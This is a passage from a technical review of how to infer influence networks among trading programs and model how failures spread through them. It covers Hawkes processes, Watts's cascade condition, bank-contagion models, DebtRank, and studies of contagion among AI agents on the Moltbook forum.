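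In *Unveiling the relation between herding and liquidity with trader lead-lag networks*, Campajola, Lillo and Tantari (2020) fitted the model to two years of euro–dollar trades by clients of a major dealer, in five-minute windows. They treated a client who did not trade in a window as having an unrecorded view. The fitting procedure starts with a trial set of influences. It uses these, and what the other traders did before and afterwards, to compute each inactive trader's expected view, then adjusts the influences to make the recorded trades more probable. It repeats these two steps until the values settle, then removes the influences that add little to the fit.

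The number of possible influences grows with the square of the number of traders, and the method cannot fill in a record that is mostly empty. Campajola and colleagues therefore excluded clients who traded in at most 30 percent of the windows. This left 68 clients over the two years, and about 16 in an average month.

They measured herding as the average view of all traders, recorded or inferred. The dealer offsets its clients' trades in a separate market among dealers. When most clients were buying euros, the dealer needed to buy euros in that market, but selling them there tended to become easier than buying them. Granger tests found more such relationships, and more consistent ones, with the inferred views than with the recorded trades alone. This suggests that the inferred views contain information about supply and demand.

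The evidence for the individual links is weaker. Campajola and colleagues hid 5 percent of the trades and used the model to infer their direction. It was right about 60 percent of the time on average and did better than simpler models in most months. In forecasts for the following month, which cannot use later trades, it was right about 55 percent of the time and did no better than a model based on the trader's own last trade and the price. Campajola and colleagues think the links mostly reflect similar strategies with different reaction times.

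The model also cannot distinguish a program that stopped trading because it hit a loss limit from one that had no reason to trade in that window. It assigns both a view about the price, so it cannot represent a withdrawal from the market, which may be the failure that an analyst studying a cascade wants to trace.

### Orders that trigger further orders

A multivariate Hawkes process uses the exact time of every order, so the analyst does not have to choose an interval. Each event raises the rate of later events, and the effect then fades. The rate at which program i sends orders is

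λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σⱼ Σₛ θᵢⱼ exp(−β(t − s)),

where μᵢ is the background rate, s runs over the times of program j's earlier orders, and β determines how quickly their effect fades. The analyst finds the values of μ and θ that make the recorded times most probable. The fitted matrix θ is the network, with a link from j to i wherever θᵢⱼ is above zero.

On average, one order from j directly triggers θᵢⱼ/β orders from i. The branching ratio is the spectral radius of the matrix of these averages. For a single program with θ = 0.3 and β = 0.5 per second, the ratio is 0.6. Each spontaneous order then leads to an average of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 orders in total, including itself. If the branching ratio is above 1, the model has no stable level of activity.

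Linkerhägner, Bortolasi and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Minimal Observation Time for Recovering Latent Hawkes Networks* that the observation time needed to recover every link grows only with the logarithm of the number of actors, so going from 100 actors to 10,000 roughly doubles it. The procedure in their proof first shortlists, for each actor, the others that tend to be active just before it. It then fits a regression to the shortlist to separate direct influence from influence that passes through a third actor.

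This result is encouraging for large markets, but it depends on strong conditions. Each actor can have only a limited number of direct influences, and these must be weak, though not arbitrarily weak. The analyst must know β, and events can raise the rate of other events but not lower it. A trading program that stops quoting when another one sells would break the last condition. The theorem also describes only how the required time grows, so an analyst cannot use it to work out whether a given market needs an hour of data or a year.

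A full model of 500 programs has 250,000 possible influences, including those of programs on themselves. *Parsimonious Hawkes Processes for temporal networks modelling* (2025) presents a simpler model that separates a few influential nodes from communities of similar ones. This model predicted events better than earlier ones, but it remains difficult to scale to many nodes.

If many programs trade more in the minute after a news announcement, any Hawkes model with a constant background rate can only account for the burst as orders triggering other orders. The fitted model then includes links that do not exist and has a branching ratio that is too high.

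### False links from shared news and shared code

News alone could also explain the 20 joint intervals of A and B. Suppose news arrives in 100 of the 1,000 intervals. A is active in 50 of these and in 50 of the 900 quiet intervals, while B is active in 36 and 44 respectively. If neither program responds to the other, both will be active in about 50 × 36 / 100 = 18 news intervals and 50 × 44 / 900 = 2.4 quiet ones, or 20.4 in total. The expected count under the basic test is only 8, because the test assumes that each program is equally likely to be active in every interval. Testing the news intervals and the quiet ones separately would remove the false link.

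Catalano and Mantegna (2026), in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, measured how much error this simplification causes. They compared the hypergeometric test with a stricter benchmark that also preserves how many actors share each item. In trading data, the items would be time intervals. In sparse data, the hypergeometric test underestimates the expected number of coincidences by a factor of about 1 + ρ, where ρ is the variance of the number of actors per item divided by the square of its mean.

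| Actors and shared items | ρ | Links in benchmark | Links in hypergeometric test | Extra links | Missed links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms and gene families | 0.867 | 882 | 2,067 | 1,185 | 0 |
| Countries and exported products | 0.264 | 672 | 1,532 | 860 | 0 |
| Ingredients and recipes | 0.021 | 373 | 293 | 0 | 80 |

With very unequal items, more than half of the accepted links were absent from the benchmark. An analyst can compute ρ for a trading record before deciding whether the basic test is adequate. News can still produce false links under the stricter benchmark, which corrects only for intervals that are busy overall. For example, an announcement about oil might activate ten oil-trading programs on an otherwise quiet morning, and those ten would still appear linked.

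Identical code is harder to deal with. Suppose two copies of a program buy whenever the price rises above its 20-minute average, and one copy runs a second later than the other. The first copy's orders predict the second's almost perfectly, so with fine enough time steps all four methods can find a link from the first to the second. Yet if the first copy's trades are too small to move the price, switching it off would not change the second copy's orders.

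### Checks on an inferred link

Conditioning on the price can remove a false link between two programs that use the same signal, provided the model includes that signal. Campajola and colleagues included the return over the last five minutes, which would not fully account for programs that follow a 20-minute average. Conditioning on the price after program A's sale can also remove a real effect if the sale influenced program B through the price. To avoid this, the analyst can include only prices from before A acted.

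Shuffling the data shows how many links a method finds when there are none. When Tumminello and colleagues rewired their data at random, the Bonferroni network was empty in every case. But a random shuffle also destroys the effects of news, so this check cannot rule out links that news created. A better test for trading data is to compare program A's trades on Monday with program B's on Tuesday. This preserves the effects of the rush at the opening and of announcements that come at the same time every day, but removes any influence of one program on the other. It still cannot rule out links created by one-off news.

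Simulated markets let the analyst compare the inferred links with the true ones. Campajola and colleagues simulated 20 traders over 2,000 steps, with about half the views missing, and recovered the influences with a typical error of about 5 percent relative to their overall strength. They regard this as the best case because they used the same model to generate and analyse the data. A harder test would include a news feed and several copies of one program but no influence between traders, so every link the method found would be false.

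*Evidential Reconstruction of Network from Time Series* (2026) tests an inferred network by simulating a spreading process on it and comparing how often each node is infected in the simulation and in the original data. A poor match is a good reason to reject the network, but a good match is weaker evidence for it because different networks can produce the same infection frequencies.

Comparing inferred links with independent records is a stronger check. *Influence network reconstruction from discrete time-series of count data* (2025) fitted a Hawkes model to the number of emails each person sent, without using any information about recipients, and identified two of the top sender–receiver pairs. Trading programs seldom leave such a record of whom they react to. A firm that runs several of them can instead pause one at random times and see whether the others behave differently. News and shared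 code would affect the others equally whether or not the paused program was running, so a consistent difference would be good evidence that this program influences them.

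## Choosing a rule for how failure spreads

A map of links shows which programs can affect which others, but not how much disruption makes a program fail. For that the analyst needs a contagion rule, an assumption about how a node's state changes when its neighbours' states change. The same network can be safe under one rule and dangerous under another.

### One contact or several

In simple contagion, one affected neighbour can be enough to make a node fail. Each affected neighbour independently passes the failure on with probability β, so a node with m affected neighbours fails with probability 1 − (1 − β)^m. With β = 0.2, this is 20 percent for one affected neighbour, 36 percent for two and 59 percent for four. The cable shop's repricing program follows a single source, so it is an extreme case in which one wrong price is always enough.

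In threshold contagion, a node fails only when enough of its neighbours have failed. For example, a program that uses the median of five price feeds gives a sensible price while one or two feeds are wrong, but a wrong price if three err in the same direction.

The threshold can be a number of neighbours or a fraction of them, and the choice determines how extra links affect a node. If a program fails once 20 percent of its sources are wrong, adding sources makes each one less important, but if a single wrong source is enough, each added source is another that can make it fail.

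### Watts's cascade condition

The sociologist Duncan Watts introduced the standard threshold model in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002) to explain why a system can withstand many small shocks and then collapse after one that looks no different. Each node is either off or on, where "on" can mean failed. A node switches on when at least a fraction φ of its neighbours are on, and it never switches back. The network is random and very large, and the cascade starts from one node.

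At first, no node has more than one affected neighbour, because a large sparse random network contains almost no short loops. The cascade can therefore grow only through nodes that a single affected neighbour can switch on, which Watts calls vulnerable. A node with k neighbours is vulnerable if 1/k is at least the threshold φ, so k can be at most 1/φ. With φ = 0.18, 1/φ is about 5.6, so nodes with up to five links are vulnerable.

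To see whether the cascade keeps growing, follow a link from a failed node to its neighbour. Let p(k) be the share of nodes with k links and z the average number of links. The neighbour has k links with probability k·p(k)/z, because a node with more links is more often found at the end of one. If it is vulnerable, it fails and puts its other k − 1 neighbours at risk. One link at risk therefore leads to an average of

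Σ k(k − 1) p(k) / z

new ones, where the sum includes only vulnerable degrees. If this growth factor is above 1, or in other words if Σ k(k − 1) p(k) > z, the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that contains a fixed share of even an infinite network. A single failure can then start what Watts calls a global cascade. If the factor is below 1, the vulnerable nodes lie in small separate groups and the cascade dies out.

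In an Erdős–Rényi random graph, the degrees follow a Poisson distribution with mean z, so k(k − 1) p(k) equals z² p(k − 2). If nodes of degree five or less are vulnerable, the growth factor is therefore z times the probability that a Poisson variable with mean z is at most 3.

| Average degree z | Vulnerable nodes | Growth factor | Global cascades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.98 | Not possible |
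| 2 | 98% | 1.71 | Possible |
| 3 | 92% | 1.94 | Possible |
| 4 | 79% | 1.73 | Possible |
| 5 | 62% | 1.33 | Possible |
| 6 | 45% | 0.91 | Not possible |

Global cascades are possible when z is between about 1.02 and 5.76. Below this range, the network has too few links to carry a failure far. Above it, too many nodes have enough neighbours to withstand the loss of one. At z = 6, almost half the nodes are still vulnerable, but they have few links, so they are poor at passing a failure on.

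The upper limit is exact only for an infinite network. In a simulation with 1,000 nodes, apparently with the same threshold, Watts still saw one global cascade in 1,000 trials at z = 6.14. The condition can also miss cascades in networks with many triangles, where two neighbours of the same node can fail early. Software networks often have such triangles, so an analyst should simulate the cascade on the actual network as well as check the condition.

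### Rare but very large cascades

Near the lower limit, cascades are small because the network is split into disconnected groups, and a cascade that starts from one node cannot leave its group. At z = 1.05, the largest group contains only about 9 percent of the nodes.

Cascades near the upper limit work differently. At z = 5.7, Watts's equations give a connected cluster of vulnerable nodes that makes up only about 4 percent of the network. A randomly chosen first failure is in or next to this cluster about 11 percent of the time, and otherwise it barely spreads. But if the whole cluster fails, many of the remaining nodes have two failed neighbours instead of one. Two are enough to bring down any node with 6 to 11 links, which is about half of the nodes. Their failures then bring down nodes with even more links. Watts offers this sequence as a plausible explanation, but does not prove it,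 for why global cascades in his simulations typically reached the entire connected part of the network, which at z = 5.7 is 99.7 percent of the nodes.

As z approaches the upper limit, global cascades become rarer and larger until they suddenly disappear, which is an extreme form of robust-yet-fragile behaviour. At z = 5.7, an engineer who tests the system by failing ten random nodes, one at a time, has about a 30 percent chance of seeing no large cascade. Closer to the limit, even hundreds of tests could fail to trigger one.

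### Hubs and unequal thresholds

Whether hubs help a failure to spread depends on the contagion rule. Two random networks can both have an average degree of 4, one with a Poisson degree distribution and the other with 2 links at 90 percent of its nodes and 22 links at the other 10 percent. Under simple contagion, every node can pass the failure on, so the growth factor, β Σ k(k − 1) p(k) / z, sums over all degrees.

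| Network | Smallest β for global spread under simple contagion | Growth factor with a threshold of 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| 90% with 2 links, 10% with 22 | 0.083 | 0.45 |

The hubs make the network three times as easy to infect under simple contagion but protect it under threshold contagion, because four of a hub's 22 neighbours must fail before the hub does. Watts found the same protective effect in networks with a power-law degree distribution, where a few nodes have very many links. However, a cascade that starts at a hub has more chances to reach the vulnerable cluster, so in networks with a very uneven degree distribution, the best-connected nodes are far more likely than average ones to start a global cascade.

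Differences in the thresholds have the opposite effect. Suppose half the nodes in the Poisson network have a threshold of 0.05 and the other half 0.31. The links are unchanged and the average threshold is still 0.18, but at z = 6 the growth factor rises from 0.91 to 3.05, which makes global cascades possible. An analyst who knew only the topology and the average threshold would wrongly conclude that they were impossible.

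### Bank networks near the upper limit

*Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008) adapts Watts's method to banks. Links run from each borrowing bank to its lenders. Loans to other banks make up 20 percent of each bank's assets, split equally among its borrowers, and its capital is 4 percent of its assets. When a borrower defaults, the lender loses the whole loan. If one borrower defaults, a bank with four borrowers loses 5 percent of its assets, which is more than its capital, so it fails too, while a bank with six borrowers loses 3.3 percent and survives.

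The cascade condition is nearly the same as before. Contagion can spread widely when the sum of j·k·p(j, k) over vulnerable banks exceeds the average degree z, where j is the number of a bank's debtors and k is the number of its creditors. A bank is safer when it has many debtors, but its failure is more dangerous when it has many creditors.

Gai and Kapadia simulated 1,000 random networks of 1,000 banks for each value of z. In each network, they wiped out one bank's outside assets and counted the result as contagion if more than 5 percent of banks failed. The probability of contagion peaked at about 0.8, when z was between 3 and 4. For values of z above 8, contagion occurred in at most five of the 1,000 networks, but whenever it did, all the banks failed.

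They argue that real banking systems lie near or above the upper limit, since crises are rare in developed countries and one empirical study found an average of 15 links per institution. A recession that reduced every bank's capital would widen the window, possibly enough to include such a system. In the later version of the paper, *Contagion in financial networks*, Gai and Kapadia (2010) add that the system's ability to withstand fairly large shocks before 2007 was not a reliable guide to its robustness afterwards.

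These results assume that the simulated banks are identical, the network is random, and the links stay fixed during the cascade. The analyst should check these assumptions before applying the results elsewhere. Gai and Kapadia defend the last assumption by arguing that contagion moves too fast for banks to react. They also tried letting lenders recover part of their loans, which made contagion less likely but did not change the overall pattern.

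The most important assumption for software is that a bank with more debtors lends less to each. If a bank's total lending grew faster than its number of debtors, extra links would always increase the risk. Gai and Kapadia consider this implausible for banks, but something similar is common among programs. An agent that reads twenty feeds and acts on any of them is more at risk than one that reads five, and a network of such agents does not become safe at high connectivity.

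Unequal loans also weaken the protection. A bank with ten debtors is still vulnerable if one of them owes half the total. *On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights* (Hurd and Gleeson, 2012) extends Watts's calculation to this case by letting link weights vary at random.

### Small shocks and large shocks

In Gai and Kapadia's dense networks, the outcome depends on where the first failure happens. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) shows that it can also depend on the size of the first loss. In its model, *n* banks owe one another money, and every bank has the same total claims and total debts. Each bank earns *a* and must first pay *v* to outside creditors, such as depositors, leaving a surplus of *a* − *v*. One bank then suffers a loss of *ε*. A bank that cannot pay in full divides what remains among its bank creditors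 in proportion to what it owes them.

The critical size of the loss is n(a − v), the banks' combined surplus. The results hold when debts between banks are large enough to spread contagion and a bank in trouble can raise almost nothing by selling its long-term investments.

Suppose there are ten banks, each with a surplus of 1 and debts of 20 to other banks. The critical loss is then 10.

| Pattern of debts | Banks that fail after a loss of 8 | Banks that fail after a loss of 12 |
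|---|---|---|
| Complete: each bank owes all the others | 1 | 10 |
| Ring: each bank owes one other | 7 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, complete inside | 5 | 5 |

After the loss of 8, the first bank uses up its surplus of 1 and pays its creditors 7 less than it owes them. In the complete network, each of the nine creditors loses 0.78, which is less than its surplus. In the ring, a single creditor loses 7, covers 1 from its surplus and passes on 6. The next bank passes on 5, and so on until the loss is absorbed. This agrees with Allen and Gale's result for four regions.

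After the loss of 12, each creditor in the complete network loses at least 1.22, so they all fail. The dense links that absorbed the smaller loss now spread the larger one. With two separate groups, the loss cannot reach the other five banks, but the first bank's depositors lose 7, compared with only 2 in the complete network. Acemoglu and colleagues judge networks by the number of failures, because each failure destroys a long-term investment. By that measure the divided network is better, though someone who cared mainly about the depositors would prefer the complete one.

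This rule suits services that take over one another's work. If one of ten servers fails and the other nine divide its traffic, all nine can overload unless each has enough spare capacity.

### Integration and diversification

"More connected" can mean that actors depend more heavily on one another or that each depends on more actors. *Financial Networks and Contagion* (2014), by Matthew Elliott, Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson, calls the first integration and the second diversification. In their model, organisations own outside assets and shares in one another. An organisation fails when its value falls below a critical level, and its owners share the extra cost of its failure.

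In their *Online Appendix*, Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2014) work through the case of two organisations that each own half of the other. If C is the matrix of cross-holdings and Ĉ the diagonal matrix of the shares left to outside investors, the matrix of dependencies is

A = Ĉ(I − C)⁻¹.

Here each organisation depends 2/3 on its own assets and 1/3 on the other's. The first organisation's outside investors directly receive half of any income from its assets. The other half goes to the second organisation, which returns half of it to the first, and the investors receive half of that, or another eighth of the income. This repeats, so their total share is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3.

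The effect of integration can rise and then fall. Suppose the first organisation's assets lose €9 million, either organisation fails if its value drops by more than €5.5 million, and a failure costs a further €8 million.

| Share each owns of the other | First organisation's initial loss | Second organisation's initial loss | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €9.0m | €0 | First only |
| 50% | €6.0m | €3.0m | Both |
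| 80% | €5.0m | €4.0m | None |

With 50 percent cross-holdings, the first organisation fails and the second bears a third of the failure cost, which raises its loss to €5.7 million. With 80 percent cross-holdings, the two organisations share the original loss so evenly that neither fails.

Diversification follows a similar pattern for a different reason. With very few links, a failure can't spread far. As links are added, the network first becomes connected enough for cascades to spread. With still more links, each organisation's exposure to any other becomes small enough that it can survive the other's failure. Elliott and colleagues found that cascades were worst at intermediate levels of both integration and diversification. In their model, cross-holdings are known and fixed, and losses pass in proportion to ownership.

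### Finding the rule in data

For programs, the analyst can often start with the code. A program that acts on any one source corresponds to a threshold of one neighbour, one that takes a vote among several sources to a fractional threshold, and one that accepts new work until its queue is full to the sharing of losses in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues.

If the code is not available, the analyst can estimate a response function, which is the measured probability that an actor changes state given how many neighbours it has and how many of them have changed. It is most useful to compare actors that have the same number of affected neighbours but different totals. Under simple contagion with β = 0.2, a program with two affected neighbours fails 36 percent of the time whether it has 5 neighbours or 20. Under a fractional threshold of 0.18, it always fails if it has 5 neighbours but never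 if it has 20, because it would then need four affected neighbours.

Averages over many actors can hide the rule each actor follows. Suppose 1,000 programs each have ten neighbours and a sharp threshold, with one tenth of the programs failing at one affected neighbour, another tenth at two, and so on. The share that has failed then rises in a straight line with the number of affected neighbours, so the thresholds are not visible in the average. To detect them, the analyst has to observe the same program several times with different numbers of affected neighbours. In a test environment, an engineer can corrupt one input, then two, then three, and record when the output changes. The same test works on AI agents built on language models, although their answers can vary from one run to the next.

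All of these rules treat an actor as either failed or not. Many programs get gradually slower or less accurate instead, and DebtRank can represent such partial distress.

### What spreads on Moltbook

Moltbook is a useful test of these ideas because some of its distributions have very heavy tails. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) studied the forum's first eight months and found that the share of posts with n comments falls roughly as n^−2.22. For communities with n subscribers, the exponent is 2.40. These exponents alone don't establish that Moltbook has no epidemic threshold, which would mean that even a barely contagious message could spread through much of the network. The threshold does vanish under simple contagion if the degrees have an exponent between 2 and 3, because the sum of k(k − 1) p(k) in the formula then grows without limit in ever larger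 networks, so any β above zero is enough.

But a heavy tail alone does not establish this conclusion. The formula requires the degrees of agents, but De Marzo and colleagues' exponents describe posts and communities. Over the full period, a distribution with a cutoff also fits the comment counts better than a pure power law, and a cutoff in the degrees would restore a threshold above zero. In a directed network, the growth factor is β times the average of j·k, divided by z, where j is the number of accounts that influence an agent and k is the number it influences. If j and k are unrelated, the factor is βz, however heavy the tails are. The lack of overlap between the top commenters and top authors in Price and colleagues' study suggests that few agents are hubs in both directions.

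The conclusion also assumes simple contagion. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, tested how the chance of adopting a phrase changes with the number of exposures to it. They used an archive of 90,704 agents from 28 January to 20 February 2026. They wanted to know whether adoption rises linearly, as they expected under simple contagion, accelerates, as it would if agents needed several exposures, or saturates, with each exposure adding less. Their logistic regression gives

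log-odds of adoption = −4.88 + 0.328m − 0.0074m²,

where m is the number of exposures. They concluded from the negative last term that adoption saturates.

Saturation would not rule out simple contagion, because the formula 1 − (1 − β)^m also flattens as exposures increase, since an actor that has already adopted something cannot adopt it again. The regression is also weaker evidence of saturation than its negative term suggests, because that term describes log-odds. Converted to probabilities, the fitted curve rises from 0.8 percent with no exposure to 3.2 percent after five exposures and 8.8 percent after ten. Each exposure adds more than the last until about the thirteenth, when the curve begins to flatten. It peaks at 22 percent after 22 exposures and then falls.

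Yee and Koh's second model, a Cox regression, gives the opposite result. It estimates the rate at which agents that have not yet adopted a phrase do so, and each further exposure is associated with a 47 percent lower rate. One possible reason is that the agents most inclined to use a phrase adopt it early, so those left after many exposures are the reluctant ones. Because the two models differ on the direction of the effect, the data do not establish a contagion rule for Moltbook.

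A more basic problem is how the study traces cascades. The study counts posts as one cascade if they share a phrase of two to five words that at least two agents used, and treats the earliest post as the source. Yee and Koh acknowledge that this misses agents who adopt an idea in other words. It can also find cascades where nothing spread, because two agents with the same owner or language model may produce the same two-word phrase without either having read the other. The 10,323 cascades contain about 8.6 million adoptions, or 95 per agent in just over three weeks, so many of them are probably ordinary shared vocabulary. The archive records what agents wrote but not what they read, so any count of exposures is partly a guess. A cleaner test would insert an invented word into the feeds of randomly selected agents and vary how many times each agent sees it.

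Reply chains avoid part of this problem, because the platform records which message each reply answers. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) used them to test whether negative sentiment spreads. Negative posts drew 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones, but only 29.67 percent of replies to negative messages were negative, compared with 19.6 percent of all comments. The difference could come from contagion or from gloomy topics.

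Even if all of this effect is contagion, negativity does not spread far through replies. The archive contains 1.48 million comments but only 189,441 replies to comments, or 0.13 per comment. If negative comments get replies at this average rate, each leads to about 0.04 negative replies, far below the 1 that a chain needs to grow. De Marzo and colleagues likewise found that larger discussions on Moltbook become wider but hardly deeper, because most agents reply to the original post. An agent can still pick up a mood or an idea from a thread and carry it into a new post elsewhere, which reply chains would not record.

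## Ranking actors by the damage their failure would do

An analyst with a map of links and a contagion rule can work out which actor's failure would do the most damage. The total damage that follows from one actor's failure is its systemic importance. Analysts often use a centrality measure instead, a score based on the actor's position in the network, which is easy to compute but does not estimate the damage.

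Four services illustrate the difference. A is a data feed, B sets prices, C plans stock and D takes customers' orders. An impact of 0.5 means the complete failure of one service uses up half of what another can absorb. The value of a service is its share of the system's total worth.

| Impact of row on column | A | B | C | D | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
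| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

### What centrality measures count

Degree counts a node's links. B and C each have two outgoing links, A has one and D has none. The count leaves out the strength of the links and everything beyond a node's immediate neighbours.

A node's betweenness is the share of shortest paths between other nodes that run through it. Measured in steps, the shortest paths from A to C and from A to D both run through B, so B has the highest score and the other three have zero. A scores zero because nothing lies upstream of it, although its failure affects every other service. A longer path can also carry more of a failure's effect than the shortest one. When A fails, the direct route from B to D carries 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, while the longer route through C carries 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) accordingly warns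 that measures based on shortest paths may be hard to justify for financial contagion.

Eigenvector centrality gives a node a high score if it affects other nodes with high scores. The scores x satisfy

λxᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ,

where Wᵢⱼ is the impact of i on j and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. D affects nobody, so its score is zero, and harm to D adds nothing to the scores of B and C even though D has 40 percent of the value. The scores have no unit either, because the equation still holds if the analyst doubles them all.

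In PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, each node divides its score among the nodes it links to, and every node also receives a small fixed amount. To rank services by influence, the analyst has each service pass its score to the services it depends on, in proportion to the weights. Because only the proportions matter, every PageRank score would stay the same if both of B's inputs became a tenth as important to it, even though A's failure would then do a tenth of the damage.

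| Service | Outgoing links | Betweenness (paths) | Eigenvector centrality (highest = 1) | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

Some measures rank A first and others rank B first, and the scores can't show which ranking is right because none of them is an amount of money or lost output. The choice of measure can affect regulation. *What is the Minimal Systemic Risk in Financial Exposure Networks?* (Diem, Pichler and Thurner, 2019) mentions a proposal to set banks' extra capital requirements by their eigenvector centrality.

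### How DebtRank works

Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012) introduced a measure of loss in *DebtRank*. If bank i fails, bank j loses the amount Aⱼᵢ that it invested in i. With capital of Eⱼ to absorb losses, the impact of i on j is

Wᵢⱼ = min(1, Aⱼᵢ / Eⱼ).

If bank j has capital of €10 million and has lent €3 million to bank i, the impact of i's failure on j, Wᵢⱼ, is 0.3. Each bank j has a value vⱼ, which is its share of all the lending in the network. The direct damage from i's failure is Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ vⱼ.

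Indirect damage is harder to count because an impact that travels around a loop can be counted again on every trip. This happens if the full impact I is defined by the equation Iᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ vⱼ + β Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ Iⱼ, where β reduces the contribution of longer routes. With β close to 1, the failure of B in the example would give B itself a total distress of 1 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.4) = 1.32, which is more than complete failure.

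DebtRank avoids this by letting each node transmit only once. Every node has a distress level h between 0 (unaffected) and 1 (failed), and it is undistressed, distressed or inactive. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The failing node starts at h = 1 and is distressed. All others start at 0.
2. Each distressed node i adds Wᵢⱼhᵢ to the distress of every node j it affects, up to a maximum of 1.
3. The nodes that have just transmitted become inactive. Undistressed nodes that have just received distress become distressed.
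4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no node is distressed.

An inactive node can still receive distress but never passes it on. The DebtRank of the first node is the sum of hⱼvⱼ over all nodes at the end, minus the same sum at the start, so it leaves out the node's own loss. Multiplying DebtRank by the total value of the network converts it to an amount of money.

### Why the loop makes a difference

If A fails, B's distress rises to 0.5. B then raises C to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and D to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. In the next round, C adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to D and returns 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to B. B is now inactive, so the calculation ends with B at 0.62, C at 0.30 and D at 0.25. The DebtRank of A is

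0.3 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.346.

The 0.12 that came back to B counts as damage to B but has no further effect. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015) objected to this in a second paper called *DebtRank*. A bank might receive a small shock first and a much larger one later, and the original method would pass on only the small one. They derived a different rule from bank accounting. If a borrower loses 10 percent of its equity, which is its assets minus its debts, its lenders reduce the value of their loans to it by 10 percent. This gives

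hⱼ(t+1) = min[1, hⱼ(t) + Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ (hᵢ(t) − hᵢ(t−1))],

where the weights no longer have a maximum of 1. A node passes on every new increment of distress until it fails.

| Round | B, C, D in the 2012 version | B, C, D in the 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.62, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.62, 0.30, 0.25 |
| 5 | (finished) | 0.62, 0.372, 0.274 |
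| 6 | (finished) | 0.649, 0.372, 0.310 |
| Final | 0.62, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.658, 0.395, 0.329 |

Each trip around the loop between B and C returns 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 of the distress that left B. B's total is therefore 0.5 × (1 + 0.24 + 0.24² + …) = 0.5 / 0.76 = 0.658. Klinčić, Zlatić and colleagues (2023) give the same factor, 1 divided by 1 minus the product of the two weights, for any pair of mutually exposed banks in *Systemic risk measured by systems resiliency to initial shocks*. C ends at 0.6 × 0.658 = 0.395 and D at 0.2 × 0.658 + 0.5 × 0.395 = 0.329. A's score is now

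0.3 × 0.658 + 0.2 × 0.395 + 0.4 × 0.329 = 0.408.

Without the link from C to B, both versions would give 0.310. The two can also differ without a loop. If D affected a fifth service, the original version would pass on the 0.10 that reached D first but not the 0.15 that arrived a round later by the longer route.

Battiston and colleagues meant to exclude only routes that use the same link twice, but their rule also drops the route A–B–C–B–D, which repeats a node but no link. A looser rule should let nodes pass on only new distress. If A transmitted its full distress in every round, B's distress would reach 1 after two rounds, although A had failed only once.

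Which service looks most dangerous depends on the version. C scores 0.352 and B scores 0.320 in both versions, because their own distress is already at 1 and the loop cannot raise it. C is just ahead of A in the 2012 version but well behind A in the 2015 version.

### Thin buffers and rearranged links

Battiston and colleagues applied DebtRank to data on the Federal Reserve's emergency loans, which peaked at about $1.2 trillion during the 2008 crisis. They selected the 22 institutions that had borrowed more than $5 billion on average. The loans between these institutions were confidential, so they used the shares the institutions held in one another at the end of 2007 instead. They scaled the links so that each institution could initially survive the failure of at least five others, then strengthened the links as the institutions' market values fell.

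The average DebtRank rose from 0.08 at the beginning of the crisis to 0.52 at its peak. By then, many institutions could each affect more than 70 percent of the network's value while holding less than 10 percent of its assets. The correlation between asset size and DebtRank stayed below 0.4, which suggests that a list of the largest banks would have missed some of the most dangerous ones. In another test, an initial distress of 10 percent at every institution grew to between 22 and 65 percent, depending on the date.

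Battiston and colleagues advise caution because the network is only a stand-in for the real one. The rise from 0.08 to 0.52 is also weak evidence about topology, because they kept the shareholdings and asset sizes fixed. The whole increase came from the fall in market values, which made the same links more dangerous. The other measures they tried, including eigenvector centrality, ranked the institutions in a similar order. DebtRank's advantage here was that it measured the size of the danger and rose earlier.

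Diem and colleagues instead changed the links and kept the buffers the same. They took quarterly data on loans among the 70 largest Austrian banks from 2006 to 2008 and used an optimisation program to rearrange the loans without changing any bank's total lending, total borrowing or equity. This reduced the average DebtRank by a factor of about 3.5.

Some of this reduction may occur because DebtRank caps each impact at 1. A loan of ten times the lender's equity counts the same as a loan equal to its equity, so the program can lower the score by concentrating a bank's lending on one borrower. Diem and colleagues offer the result as a benchmark for how much risk the links contribute and do not recommend rewiring the market this way.

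### The spectral radius as a stability test

In the 2015 version, each round multiplies the latest increments of distress by the matrix of weights, so the test from the cable example applies. If the matrix's spectral radius is above 1, the increments grow until at least one node fails, however small the first shock was. In the four-service network, only the loop between B and C affects the spectral radius, which is √0.24 = 0.49.

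A failed node has nothing more to lose, so it stops transmitting losses, and the analyst removes it from the matrix before continuing. The remaining network may be stable even if the original was not, so a spectral radius above 1 does not mean that every node will fail.

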